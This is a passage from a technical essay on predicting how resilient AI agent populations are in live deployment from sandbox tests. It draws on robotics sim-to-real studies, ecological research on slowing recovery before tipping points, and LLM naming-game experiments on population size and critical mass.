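The low figure for observations covers only typos and rewording. Liu and colleagues illustrate a much larger observation gap with error rates from an earlier study of tool calls in several languages. Agents given a request in Chinese often understood it and picked the right tool, but filled in the arguments in Chinese when the tool required English. The error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B, an Alibaba model. For a team that tests the Alibaba model in English and deploys it to Chinese speakers, G is 41 percentage points. The ranking of the five models compared also changed. IBM's Granite 4.0 made the fewest errors in English and GPT-5 the second most, but GPT-5 made the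 fewest in Chinese.

In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) substantially reduced this particular gap by training models further on correct examples. So a gap measured for one version of a model may be much smaller for the next.

The four labels are also less clear-cut for agents than for robots. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models and found that disturbed tool outputs did the most damage. It classes tool outputs as observations, whereas Zhou, Yuan and colleagues class a malformed output as a change in dynamics, so the two results may conflict less than they appear to. A team measuring its own gap should list specific disturbances rather than rely on the category.

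### Narrowing the gap

The most direct remedy is system identification, which means fitting the simulator to data from the real system. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for SIMPLER, their set of simulated test environments for robot arms. They started with recordings of a real arm, which contained each command and the resulting position of the gripper. They sent the same commands to the simulated arm and calculated how far its gripper strayed from the recorded path:

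error = average distance between the two positions + average difference in orientation.

A search program then adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints to reduce this error, in three rounds that each searched a narrower range of values. Before the fitting, the simulated arm missed a drinks can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands, but afterwards it grasped the can.

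The owner of an agent population could do something similar by replaying logged messages to sandbox agents and adjusting the sandbox until its agents repeat errors as often as the live ones. But researchers can only tune what the simulator models. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the simulators of the time left out wear, slack in the gears and bending parts, and changing the joint stiffness setting would not add these effects.

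When researchers cannot measure the real values a simulator needs, they can use domain randomization, which randomly varies those values on every run in the hope that reality will fall within the range covered. Tobin and colleagues used it to train a neural network to locate small geometric objects on a table from a single camera image. They randomized the lights, the camera's position, the textures of every surface and the number of irrelevant objects, from none to ten. The textures were crude, unrealistic patterns, but the network still located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 cm on average.

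Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics of an arm that pushes a puck to a target. They varied 95 quantities, including the masses of the arm's parts, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the time between actions. If μ stands for one draw of all 95, the policy learns to maximize

E_μ [ total reward when the physics is μ ],

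the average reward over all the draws. The policy also had a memory, so it could infer from recent movements what kind of physics it was dealing with and adapt. It performed about as well on the real arm as in simulation. At OpenAI, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice of ranges, so that the simulated environments became steadily harder during training. Their policy learned only in simulation and could solve a Rubik's cube with a physical robot hand.

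Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tried the same approach on a small language model, training it on tasks with disturbed observations, actions and rewards, but never on failed tool calls. When tool calls failed, a version trained on undisturbed tasks lost 31.5 points of accuracy, while the version trained on disturbed tasks lost 23.1. The researchers attribute the smaller loss to persistence. Among the remaining failures, the share in which the model gave up without making another call fell from 47% to 34%.

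Researchers can also learn a correction and apply it to the simulator. In grounded action transformation, they train one model on real data to predict the result of an action in reality, and another to find the action that produces the same result in the simulator. Whenever the policy acts in the simulator, the corrected action replaces the original. Liu and colleagues propose an equivalent for agents, a learned function that turns the clean results of simulated tool calls into a realistic mixture of delays, errors and incomplete answers. This is still a proposal, and such a function could learn only the kinds of failure that appear in the logs.

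### Training a policy and predicting its performance

Robotics researchers use simulators to train policies that work in reality and to predict how well a given policy will work there. The most famous successes of domain randomization are in training. A resilience estimate is a prediction, so the relevant evidence is how accurately simulators predict real performance.

A simulator can be useful for training a robot even if it poorly predicts the robot's real-world performance. Tobin and colleagues trained a network in simulation that was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp. Its average error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, which understated its real error by a factor of three to five.

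Li and colleagues found that randomization can make predictions worse. They compared two versions of SIMPLER on six policies. One matched the simulated scene to photographs of the real one, and the other averaged each policy's success over scenes with randomized backgrounds, lighting and textures. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.92 with matching and 0.78 with randomization. (A correlation of 1 means that real success rises in a straight line with simulated success, and 0 means no such relationship.) The randomized scenes looked less like the real one, and some policies were more sensitive to the difference than others.

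### How well simulators predict

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation policies in a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and in a 3D scan of the same room, with 45 trips per policy in each. When the simulator used essentially the settings of a 2019 navigation contest, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. The policies had learned to cut corners by exploiting a flaw in the simulator, which let the robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped.

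Kadian and colleagues then switched sliding off and searched for the best level of random error in the robot's movements, which raised the correlation to 0.84. On a stricter measure that also penalizes detours, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88, and the number of policy pairs in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36. One policy scored 0.69 on this measure under the contest settings, 0.42 after tuning and 0.44 in reality.

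These figures probably overstate the tuned simulator's accuracy, because Kadian and colleagues picked the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine policies and the same room for which they reported the correlation. The best level of movement error was zero, which is odd because real robots move imprecisely. The researchers suggest that their model of the imprecision was wrong. Adding a feature of the real system to a simulator can evidently make the simulator less predictive if the feature is modelled badly.

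Correlation is not an ideal measure here, because it can be low even when a simulator puts every policy in the right order, and it can change a great deal through chance when the policies are about equally good. An ordinary rank correlation has a different weakness, which is that it counts a trivial misordering and a serious one alike. Li and colleagues therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy i, they find all the policies j that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and take the largest real difference in performance among them. They then average over all N policies:

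MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order.

R is real performance, and an MMRV of 0 means a perfect ranking. Suppose that 90%, 85% and 40% of agents recover within ten rounds in the live versions of designs A, B and C. If the sandbox swaps A and B, the violations are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, and the MMRV is 0.03. If it swaps B and C, they are 0, 0.45 and 0.45, and the MMRV is 0.30. The rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second mistake would matter much to an operator. The MMRV can never exceed the real difference between the best and worst designs, so a low value means little if the designs all perform about equally well.

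SIMPLER had an average MMRV of 0.056 with matched scenes, compared with 0.143 for the randomized version. Careful fitting of the joints contributed to the lower MMRV. On the can-grasping task, the MMRV was 0.031 with the fitted joints and 0.070 or 0.100 with two worse settings.

Li and colleagues also tested a prediction from simulation, where the policy Octo-Base was far more sensitive to the appearance of the robot's arm than another policy, RT-1-X. Nobody had examined this on a real robot, so the researchers covered the real arm in various kinds of gift wrap. Octo-Base was again more sensitive. This successful prediction is better evidence than a correlation with results already known.

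Later simulators have improved on some of these results. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. Across six rooms, the correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 and was never below 0.81. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks that doesn't copy any particular room, nearly all of the same policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well in reality and others badly. Similarly, a sandbox in which every design recovers from every shock wouldn't help predict which designs will be resilient in live deployment.

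The most relevant question for resilience is whether a simulator reproduces the effects of disturbances. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and checked it against more than 1,600 real trials. For the team's best policy, the model correctly predicted that irrelevant objects would harm performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most.

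Other simulators do less well at this. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with real robots on five policies and four types of disturbance. Only REALM reproduced the broad order of harm, in which unfamiliar objects lowered performance most, followed by a changed layout. VLA-Arena matched the real ranking of the five policies when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when they changed the scene's visual appearance. These figures are rough, with five policies and only five real attempts per condition, but they suggest that transfer for one type of shock is weak evidence of transfer for another.

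SIMPLER came last in that comparison, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. The policies were newer than those Li and colleagues had used, and the robot was different. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports another recent test with five policies. Its results amount to eight of ten pairs in the right order and an MMRV of 0.064. A simulator's record with one set of policies is evidence of how well it will rank the next set, but doesn't guarantee it.

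Absolute success rates transfer much less well than rankings, and simulated rates can be too high or too low. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Much of the gap on one group of tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, and the robot easily knocked it out of place. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points below real success in all but one case. Both studies found that comparisons between policies carried over, but an operator can't apply a standard discount to simulated success rates and has to find out the direction of the error for each simulator.

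### Randomizing a resilience estimate

Domain randomization can still help show how much a sandbox estimate depends on guesses. Suppose researchers expect the live deployment to have 100 to 1,000 agents, memories of 5 to 50 rounds, message delays of 0 to 3 rounds, and 0 to 50% of agents running on a weaker model. For each run, they draw these four features independently, with every value in a feature's range equally likely, and measure the response slope.

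For simplicity, suppose the slope is 0.60 when all four features are at the low end of their ranges, and each feature raises it by up to 0.08, in proportion to its position in its range. These numbers are invented but illustrate a typical spread.

| Case | Response slope | Return time |
|---|---|---|
| All four features at the low end | 0.600 | 2.5 rounds |
| 5th percentile of draws | 0.684 | 3.2 rounds |
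| Median draw | 0.760 | 4.2 rounds |
| 95th percentile of draws | 0.836 | 6.1 rounds |
| All four features at the high end | 0.920 | 12.5 rounds |
| The same, but with memories of 95 rounds | 1.000 | No recovery |

It would be a mistake for the researchers to report with 90% confidence that the return time is between 3.2 and 6.1 rounds. The 90% reflects how often they drew each combination of settings, which depends on the ranges and probabilities they chose. The live deployment has one particular combination, and there is no reason to treat it as a random draw from those ranges and probabilities.

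The live deployment may well be near the high end of all four ranges at once. A large deployment is likely to have longer delays and more agents on cheap models than a small one. Such combinations almost never occur when each value is drawn independently. A return time of ten rounds or more would occur about once in 6,000 runs, so a study with 1,000 runs would probably not include one.

The spread does support a conditional guarantee. If the assumed relationship is right and the live features are all within their ranges, the slope cannot exceed 0.92, so the population recovers from small shocks with a return time of at most 12.5 rounds. Testing the worst combination of features would establish this better than adding more random draws. But researchers first need to know which combination is worst, which is difficult if, for instance, long memories speed up recovery in small populations and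 slow it down in large ones.

The guarantee holds only within the ranges. In the last row of the table, which extends the relationship to memories of 95 rounds, the population no longer recovers. The guarantee also fails if the live system has a mechanism that the sandbox lacks. Suppose that live agents consult a shared document store where errors persist, and that this adds 0.10 to the slope whatever the other settings. The median return time then rises from 4.2 rounds to 7.1, which is longer than in about 99% of the original draws.

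The SIMPLER comparison suggests that an operator should measure whatever features of the live deployment it can, such as memory length and delays, set the sandbox to match, and randomize the rest. The results from randomization are better read as a stress test than averaged into a single forecast.

### How far the analogy goes

In one respect, agent populations should be easier to simulate than robots. Jain and colleagues traced most of the error in their untuned simulator to subtle differences between real and simulated images, such as missing shadows. A language-model agent that reads text can receive the same text in a sandbox as in live deployment.

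A more serious difference is that physics does not change in response to the robot. A table doesn't become more slippery because a policy has learned to push well, so roboticists can measure the table's friction once or draw it from a fixed range. But much of an AI agent's environment consists of other agents, whose behaviour depends on what that agent does.

The persistence that Zhou, Yuan and colleagues observed is a good example. In their tests, the first tool call always failed and the agent could recover by trying again, so persistence helped. In a live population, a tool might be failing because too many agents are calling it. Agents that keep trying would then prolong the outage, and the training that made each agent more robust would have made the population less resilient. Drawing the failure rate from even a wide range would not reveal this problem, because the rate depends on what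 the agents do. A sandbox would reveal it only if many agents shared a tool with limited capacity. Feedback from human users is harder to reproduce, because sandboxes often use language models in place of people.

Variation offers some protection against disturbances that nobody anticipated. When Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained their model on only disturbed observations and actions, its accuracy with misleading tool descriptions and names rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. When they included those misleading descriptions and names in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%, so training on the other disturbances gave only slightly more than a third of the gain. This result concerns training, however. When a simulator is used for prediction, a missing mechanism may go unnoticed until someone compares the simulator with reality, which is how Kadian and colleagues discovered the sliding.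 Varying the robot's movement error would not have removed that flaw, because it was in the simulator's collision rule.

These robotics studies also measured task success, sometimes under disturbance, but not how quickly the system recovered afterwards. They are most relevant to how much performance a system keeps during a shock. For return times they offer only an analogy, which is risky near a tipping point because a small error in the slope has a large effect on the return time.

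Finally, roboticists can run many real trials. Kadian and colleagues needed 405 real trips, or about 40 hours of robot time, to compare nine policies in one room. To do the same for agents, an operator would have to deploy several population designs and shock each one repeatedly, with real users depending on the outcome. Most operators will have one live population and a handful of accidental shocks, which is too little data to calculate a correlation or an MMRV.

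## Recovery rates of living systems in the laboratory and in the field

Ecologists have measured recovery rates in controlled populations and then looked for the same behaviour in open ones, which is the closest precedent for applying a resilience estimate outside a test environment. In the field, they often have only one lake or fishery to study and seldom see it collapse more than once. Recovery slows near a threshold in laboratory cultures, in tidal marshes and in a lake that researchers deliberately destabilised. But signs of slowing in ordinary monitoring records usually predict collapse little better than chance.

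### Yeast and cyanobacteria near collapse

In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) grew yeast in sugar water. Yeast cells break down this sugar outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have broken down, and cells multiply about 40% faster at medium density than at low density. Every day, the researchers moved a small fraction of each culture to fresh sugar water. At a dilution factor of 750, they moved one cell in 750, so raising the factor has the same effect as raising the death rate.

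At moderate dilution factors, a yeast culture settled at a stable density if it started above a critical density and died out if it started below it. Dai and colleagues tested eight dilution factors and found that the stable density fell and the critical density rose as the factor increased. The two densities meet at the tipping point, beyond which every culture dies. *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* fits a growth model to yeast data and puts the tipping point at a dilution factor of about 1,505.

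Once the cultures had settled, Dai and colleagues followed at least 46 replicates for five days and measured how long their fluctuations lasted. The typical duration rose from less than two days to more than a week as the cultures neared the tipping point. If deviations shrink exponentially, the daily response slope rose from below 0.61 to above 0.87. The return time, which the researchers estimated separately, also clearly increased.

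Replication made this measurement possible, because a single culture observed for five days gives only four pairs of consecutive days. Forty-six cultures give 184 pairs, enough to estimate a slope of 0.87 with a standard error of about 0.04.

The researchers also gave some cultures a large shock, one day in very salty water, at dilution factors between 250 and 825. Cultures at the lower factors recovered, while those at the higher ones died out. Yet fluctuations began to grow substantially only at a factor of about 1,000, and to last much longer only at about 1,200. At a factor of 825, a culture still recovered from small disturbances within about two days, but one day of salt could kill it, as Holling's distinction between two kinds of resilience would suggest.

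Earlier in 2012, Annelies Veraart and colleagues had reported slower recovery in cyanobacteria grown under light strong enough to damage cells without neighbours to shade them. They measured recovery from a shock directly, by repeatedly removing some of the cells and timing the regrowth, which slowed as they made conditions harsher. However, as Dai and colleagues point out, Veraart's team used a model to locate the tipping point, whereas the yeast experiments located it by observation.

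### A lake destabilised on purpose

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The researchers added 42 more bass in three batches over two summers. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young. The small fish hid in the shallows, gathered in shoals and declined. By August 2010, the lake resembled a neighbouring bass-dominated lake that the researchers had left alone for comparison.

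The researchers looked for warnings in the concentration of chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae the water contains. They estimated a recovery rate from each 28-day stretch of daily readings. The rate was close to zero for most of July 2009, more than a year before the food web had finished changing, and again in the first part of the 2010 season. At times, variance was also much higher than in the comparison lake.

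This is good evidence that slowing can be visible in an open ecosystem, but it comes from one manipulated lake and one comparison lake. Each estimate uses only 28 readings, so the response slope is even less certain than it would be from a single 50-round sandbox run. The result is convincing mainly because several indicators agreed for weeks and the comparison lake had the same weather. The warnings came while the food web was already changing, and the experiment was not designed to test whether anyone could still have stopped the change.

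Carpenter and colleagues write that they had created "ideal conditions" for detecting warnings. They changed the lake slowly, sampled it often and knew what change to expect.

### Ordinary monitoring records

Lake managers usually have none of these advantages. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested warning signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes. They first classified the 18 records (plant and animal plankton in each lake) and found that only four showed a tipping point of the kind that slowing should precede. Several others had changed abruptly in some other way. The classification is a best guess, because observations alone can't fully reveal the mechanism behind a shift.

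The researchers then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to one of these transitions and 242 that did not. The best family of methods, which combined several species groups, classified 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly series correctly, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%. The classic approach, which looks for trends in one series at a time, classified only 29% of yearly series correctly. All these figures overstate accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the data preparation that worked best on lakes known to have changed.

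One machine-learning model detected 92% of the transitions in monthly data but raised false alarms on 80% of the other series. At those rates, 44 transitions and 242 other series would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. Only 17% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if the model raised an alarm every time. A version of the model trained on rescaled data detected only 12% of the transitions and raised false alarms on 23% of the other series.

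More frequent measurements might help, and sensors can provide them in beehives. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes in ten Italian hives. Five hives were infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed. Beekeepers had treated the other five, which survived. The table shows how well trends in three measures separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

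| Measure | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Autocorrelation and variance often rose in the infested hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. The simplest measure, average temperature, did best. Even so, when Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the 20-minute readings, the alarm eventually went off in all ten hives. The median alarm date was September 20 for the infested hives and September 23 for the healthy ones. With only five hives in each group, all these scores are rough.

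Marten Scheffer, one of the ecologists who developed the theory, told the Wageningen University magazine Resource (2017) that nobody can predict a shift, because chance plays a part. He and his colleagues now prefer the term "indicators of resilience". This weaker claim is reasonable, since a fragile population may survive by luck. But it doesn't account for the hive results, because an indicator of resilience should at least tend to be worse in infested colonies than in healthy ones.

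### Why slowing is hard to see outside the laboratory

One reason is that disturbances in the field are rarely independent. A cold day tends to follow a cold day. Suppose a fraction s of each deviation survives to the next round, as before, but the disturbances themselves have a correlation of φ from one round to the next. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then

(s + φ) / (1 + sφ)

instead of s. With s = 0.50 and φ = 0.80, it is 0.93. An observer who took this for the response slope would calculate a return time of 14 rounds, when the true figure is 2. If φ had previously been 0.50, the autocorrelation would have risen from 0.80 to 0.93 and looked like a warning, although the population recovers exactly as fast as it did before. Proverbio and colleagues found strongly correlated disturbances of this sort in the hives.

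Mites, food shortages and bad weather can also weaken a colony at the same time, and every hive cools as winter approaches. Most of the hives, healthy or not, showed a marked temperature change in October. In lakes, plant and animal plankton could change in different ways at different times, so the result depended on which one a manager tracked.

Hive temperature is also a poor indicator of a colony's health. Bees keep the hive at around 35 °C in summer, and in some hives the temperature stayed steady while the colony shrank. Any quantity that a population actively holds constant can hide problems in this way until the population can no longer maintain it.

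A short record can also hide the warning. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a colony whose foraging bees die at a gradually increasing rate, with independent disturbances and a known tipping point. In a one-year record, they found no lasting, statistically significant warning at any sampling frequency. In a much longer run, the warning became detectable after about 1,600 days, but mites can destroy a real colony within one or two years. Sampling more often does not solve this problem, because readings taken minutes apart mostly repeat the same information.

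Connections between populations can also weaken the warning signal. In yeast cultures that exchange cells, fluctuations still grow before a collapse, but less than in isolated cultures. Migration may smooth out the local differences that would otherwise serve as a warning.

Finally, many collapses occur without recovery slowing first. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, list three such cases: chance fluctuations can carry a population over the threshold while it is still far from the tipping point, conditions can change faster than the population can follow, and a severe shock can overwhelm it, as the salt did to the yeast. In some models, recovery even speeds up before the transition. The warning signals can also appear before a smooth and harmless change, so they cannot show for certain whether a collapse is coming.

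The clearest example of a transition without slowing comes from a large study of a non-living system, icy roads. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions*, examined 2,427 occasions on which South Korean roads iced over. On the same scale as in the table above, trends in autocorrelation scored 0.51 and trends in variance 0.49. A second network of stations, with 3,091 more icings, gave almost identical scores. Yi and Seo also tested their method on artificial data with a declining recovery rate, and the scores rose to 0.64 and 0.62, though the method would have missed a very small decline. Recent weather and the current state of the road, by contrast, scored 0.89 at predicting ice three hours ahead, so it is better to monitor the cause of a transition when that cause comes from outside the system.

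Most of these difficulties can arise in any open population: correlated disturbances, several causes, misleading proxies, short records, links between places and sudden outside shocks. Others are specific to organisms. Yeast and bees recover by breeding, so a population that has lost too many members may be unable to recover. Each attempt to measure recovery also takes as long as the organisms need to grow. Their physiology ties them to the seasons. They also adapt biologically, and *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015) reports that adaptation in cyanobacteria can drastically change how a population responds to management.

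### Measuring recovery directly

Nearly all of these failures come from inferring recovery from natural fluctuations. *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation* (van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues, 2017) compared that approach with direct measurement. Marsh plants lower on the shore spend more time under water, and beyond some limit the marsh turns to bare mud. At two Dutch sites, the researchers used more than 25 years of aerial photographs to measure how long each bare patch took to grow back. They also planted tufts of grass at six heights on the shore, clipped five at each height to the ground, left five uncut, and compared their growth after about four months. In a similar experiment in Maryland, they grew plants in 108 pipes and clipped those in half of the pipes.

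The photographs and all three experiments showed slower recovery in wetter places. The indirect signals (spatial variance and the similarity of neighbouring patches) showed a significant trend at only one of the two Dutch sites. They also barely changed until plants spent about a third of the time under water, whereas directly measured recovery slowed steadily along the whole shore.

Recovery slowed in a similar pattern in the Dutch and Maryland marshes, but their thresholds for collapse differed. The Dutch marshes collapsed where water covered them 47% and 43% of the time. The Maryland plants, a different species in a place with very small tides, could survive up to about 90%. A manager using the Dutch results could have predicted which parts of the Maryland marsh would recover slowest, but would have been badly wrong about where the marsh would disappear. The study compared places at different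 heights, so it did not test whether slowing recovery predicts when a particular marsh will collapse.

Thresholds can differ even between similar systems. *A whole-ecosystem experiment reveals flow-induced shifts in a stream community* describes an experiment in which researchers diverted between 20% and 90% of the water from a stream in the tropical Andes. Cyanobacteria on the stream bed increased greatly once 60% of the flow was gone. In a survey with more than 1,450 measurements from streams in the region, the threshold was 40 to 50%. The two figures are close by ecological standards, but a water company that relied on the experiment and took 55% would probably have exceeded the threshold in many of the surveyed streams.

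### The dispute over small experiments

In 1996, fifteen years before the lake experiment was published, Stephen Carpenter argued that microcosms, small enclosed experiments in bottles or tanks, have limited relevance to whole ecosystems because they leave out large and long-lived animals and end before slow processes can matter. He also thought that without field studies on the right scale, microcosms could distract ecologists from important questions. His lake experiment illustrates the problem, because the change depended on bass breeding, their young growing large enough to hunt, and small fish fleeing to the shallows, none of which could happen in a flask.

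Defenders of microcosms reply that a flask is meant to test a theory, so it need not resemble a lake. Researchers can run dozens of copies, push them past the point of collapse and change one condition at a time. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast work, told MIT News that sudden changes occur in the wild but their causes there are very hard to prove. Some natural systems are small enough to offer a compromise. Sirota et al. (2013) used the tiny ecosystems of pitcher plants, where heavy loads of organic matter reliably pushed oxygen levels past a tipping point, in some cases after about 45 hours.

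Microcosms can also help rule out warning signals. Theorists had proposed skewness, the lopsidedness of fluctuations, as another signal, but Dai and colleagues found no systematic change in it across 46 matched cultures, and simulations suggested that none would be detectable in a sample of that size. Skewness is therefore a poor candidate for monitoring a single lake, which has no replicates.

The later field studies support the defenders on the mechanism, since recovery slowed in the lake and the marshes much as it had in the flasks. But they support Carpenter on prediction, because the yeast experiments could not have revealed how rarely real lakes pass the right kind of tipping point, or that temperatures in healthy and dying hives would show the same trends.

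The biological obstacles mostly disappear for agent populations, because an owner can restore a failed agent from a saved copy and a population may complete thousands of rounds in a day. The general obstacles remain. Changes in user demand can persist as changes in weather do, and a sudden outside failure may give no warning. The marsh results suggest that an operator who can safely cause small shocks should measure recovery time directly, and should be more willing to carry over a ranking than a threshold from the sandbox to live deployment.

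## Differences in population size

Most sandboxes hold tens of agents, like the 25 in CIVA, while a live marketplace might have thousands. Size matters partly because random errors average out less in a small population. Suppose each agent independently answers correctly 80% of the time, and the population tips into a worse regime if the share of correct answers falls to 60% or lower in any round. With 25 agents, this happens by chance about once in 58 rounds. With 2,500 agents, it effectively never happens, because the share rarely strays more than two or three percentage points from 80%. The small population therefore looks fragile even though its agents are identical to those in the large one.

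This is a finite-size effect, meaning that it arises from chance fluctuations in a small population and fades as the population grows. A large enough sandbox would be sufficient if nothing else changed with size, but agents in a larger population may also see different information and have a different pattern of links, and the effects of those differences need not fade.

### From one agent's choices to a population of any size

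Running thousands of agents that call a language model at every step is expensive. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to avoid most of that cost in a simple setting called the naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention that a larger population exists. Neither word is better, but after enough encounters the whole population usually settles on one.

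An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 memory states, including the shorter memories at the start. The researchers put each state into a prompt and recorded the probability the model gave each word. These probabilities fully describe how the agent behaves in the game. To simulate an agent, the researchers looked up its current memory state and drew a word at random with the stored probability, without calling the model again. They did this for eleven pairs of words and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

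They also checked the shortcut of using stored probabilities instead of calling the model for every choice. For Phi-4 with a shorter memory, the stored probabilities differed significantly from the model's choices in generated text in 4 of 64 memory states, about as many as chance would produce. In three further cases, they ran populations that called the model for every choice, and these settled on each word about as often as the simulated populations did.

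In small populations, the outcome was largely luck. A word that gained an early lead soon filled most agents' memories and took over, so repeated runs ended differently. As populations grew, one word won more often. For one pair of words with GPT-4o, the same word won 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the size increased. The outcome became certain at 2 agents when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but only at about 10,000 when QwQ chose between "Black" and "White".

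A team that shocks a small population and sees it recover in 63% of runs therefore shouldn't expect 63% of large deployments to recover. If recovery behaves like the naming game, either all of them will recover or none will. The more common outcome in a small population usually becomes certain in a large one, but very small populations can be misleading. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference reversed only in populations of six or more. For two other word pairs, small Llama populations reached agreement, but large ones remained permanently divided.

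The time to reach agreement also changed with population size. Small populations agreed within a few rounds. At intermediate sizes, many runs reached agreement quickly but some stayed divided for a long time. In very large populations, nearly all runs took about the same time. A few slow runs could therefore strongly affect the average recovery time measured in a medium-sized sandbox.

### Recovery in a very large population

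To explain why large populations are predictable, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which describes a large population by letting each agent respond to the population average. Their equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of agents in memory state k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The double sum is the flow of agents into state k, and −x_k is the flow out. The equation is deterministic because, in an infinite population, the share of agents in each state equals the expected share.

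The equation also gives a recovery rate. Suppose all agents remember the same single word and a small shock changes a few memories. Close to full agreement, the deviation eventually shrinks or grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the equation at that point (the growth rate of the part of the deviation that fades most slowly). If λ is negative, the population recovers, more slowly the closer λ is to zero. If λ is positive, the agreement is unstable. The response slope s defined earlier equals e^λ if a round is the time in which each agent has one encounter on average.

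For QwQ, Flint and colleagues calculated λ = −0.447 when the population agrees on "woman" and λ = −0.028 when it agrees on "man". These correspond to slopes of 0.64 and 0.97, and return times of about 3 and 36 rounds. The model, game and population size are the same in both cases, so no single return time describes a large QwQ population.

Researchers can get this estimate by querying one agent, but it applies only to small deviations. For Llama agents that agree on "short", λ is −0.071, which implies recovery with a return time of about 15 rounds. Yet Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same stored probabilities in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* and found that 10,000 agents abandoned this agreement without any outside push. Perhaps the population recovers only from tiny deviations, and ordinary fluctuations among 10,000 agents are already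 too large.

### Critical mass depends on the challenger

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, used the same approach to measure critical mass. They began with a population that agreed on one word and committed a fraction p of the agents to always using another. They searched, in steps of one percentage point, for the smallest p at which the second word took over within 1,000 rounds. To model very large populations, they added a term for encounters with committed agents to the mean-field equation, and confirmed that the equation reproduced the thresholds from simulations.

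In small populations, the critical mass varied from run to run. As the population grew, it rose for some pairs of words and fell for others before stabilizing. A researcher therefore can't assume that a small sandbox underestimates resilience, or apply the same size correction to every threshold.

Even the settled value depends on which behaviour the population has adopted and which one challenges it. The researchers tested eight words for emotions. With a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of agents could move the population from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse took more than 63%. Someone who tested "joy" only against "sadness" would therefore conclude that the population was extremely stable, even though a committed 21% was enough to replace "joy" with "anger". A population that agreed on "trust" switched to "anticipation" with no committed agents, and no number of committed agents could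 move a population from "anticipation" to "trust".

A population can sometimes also move to a new convention through an intermediate one, with fewer committed agents than a direct change would need. Such routes were uncommon, but because they exist, a threshold measured in a direct test may overstate resilience. Adding an option that no agent promotes can also raise or lower the critical mass. Agents in a live deployment usually have many options, so a shock test with only one alternative doesn't measure stability in general. Researchers would learn more from testing several alternatives that users, tools or attackers are likely to introduce.

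### When agents can see everyone

In the naming game, an agent learns about the population from only one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead gave each agent a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, which were arbitrary letters. The agent replied with the opinion it chose to support. Agents updated one at a time, in random order.

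Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone has the first opinion. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion approximately followed

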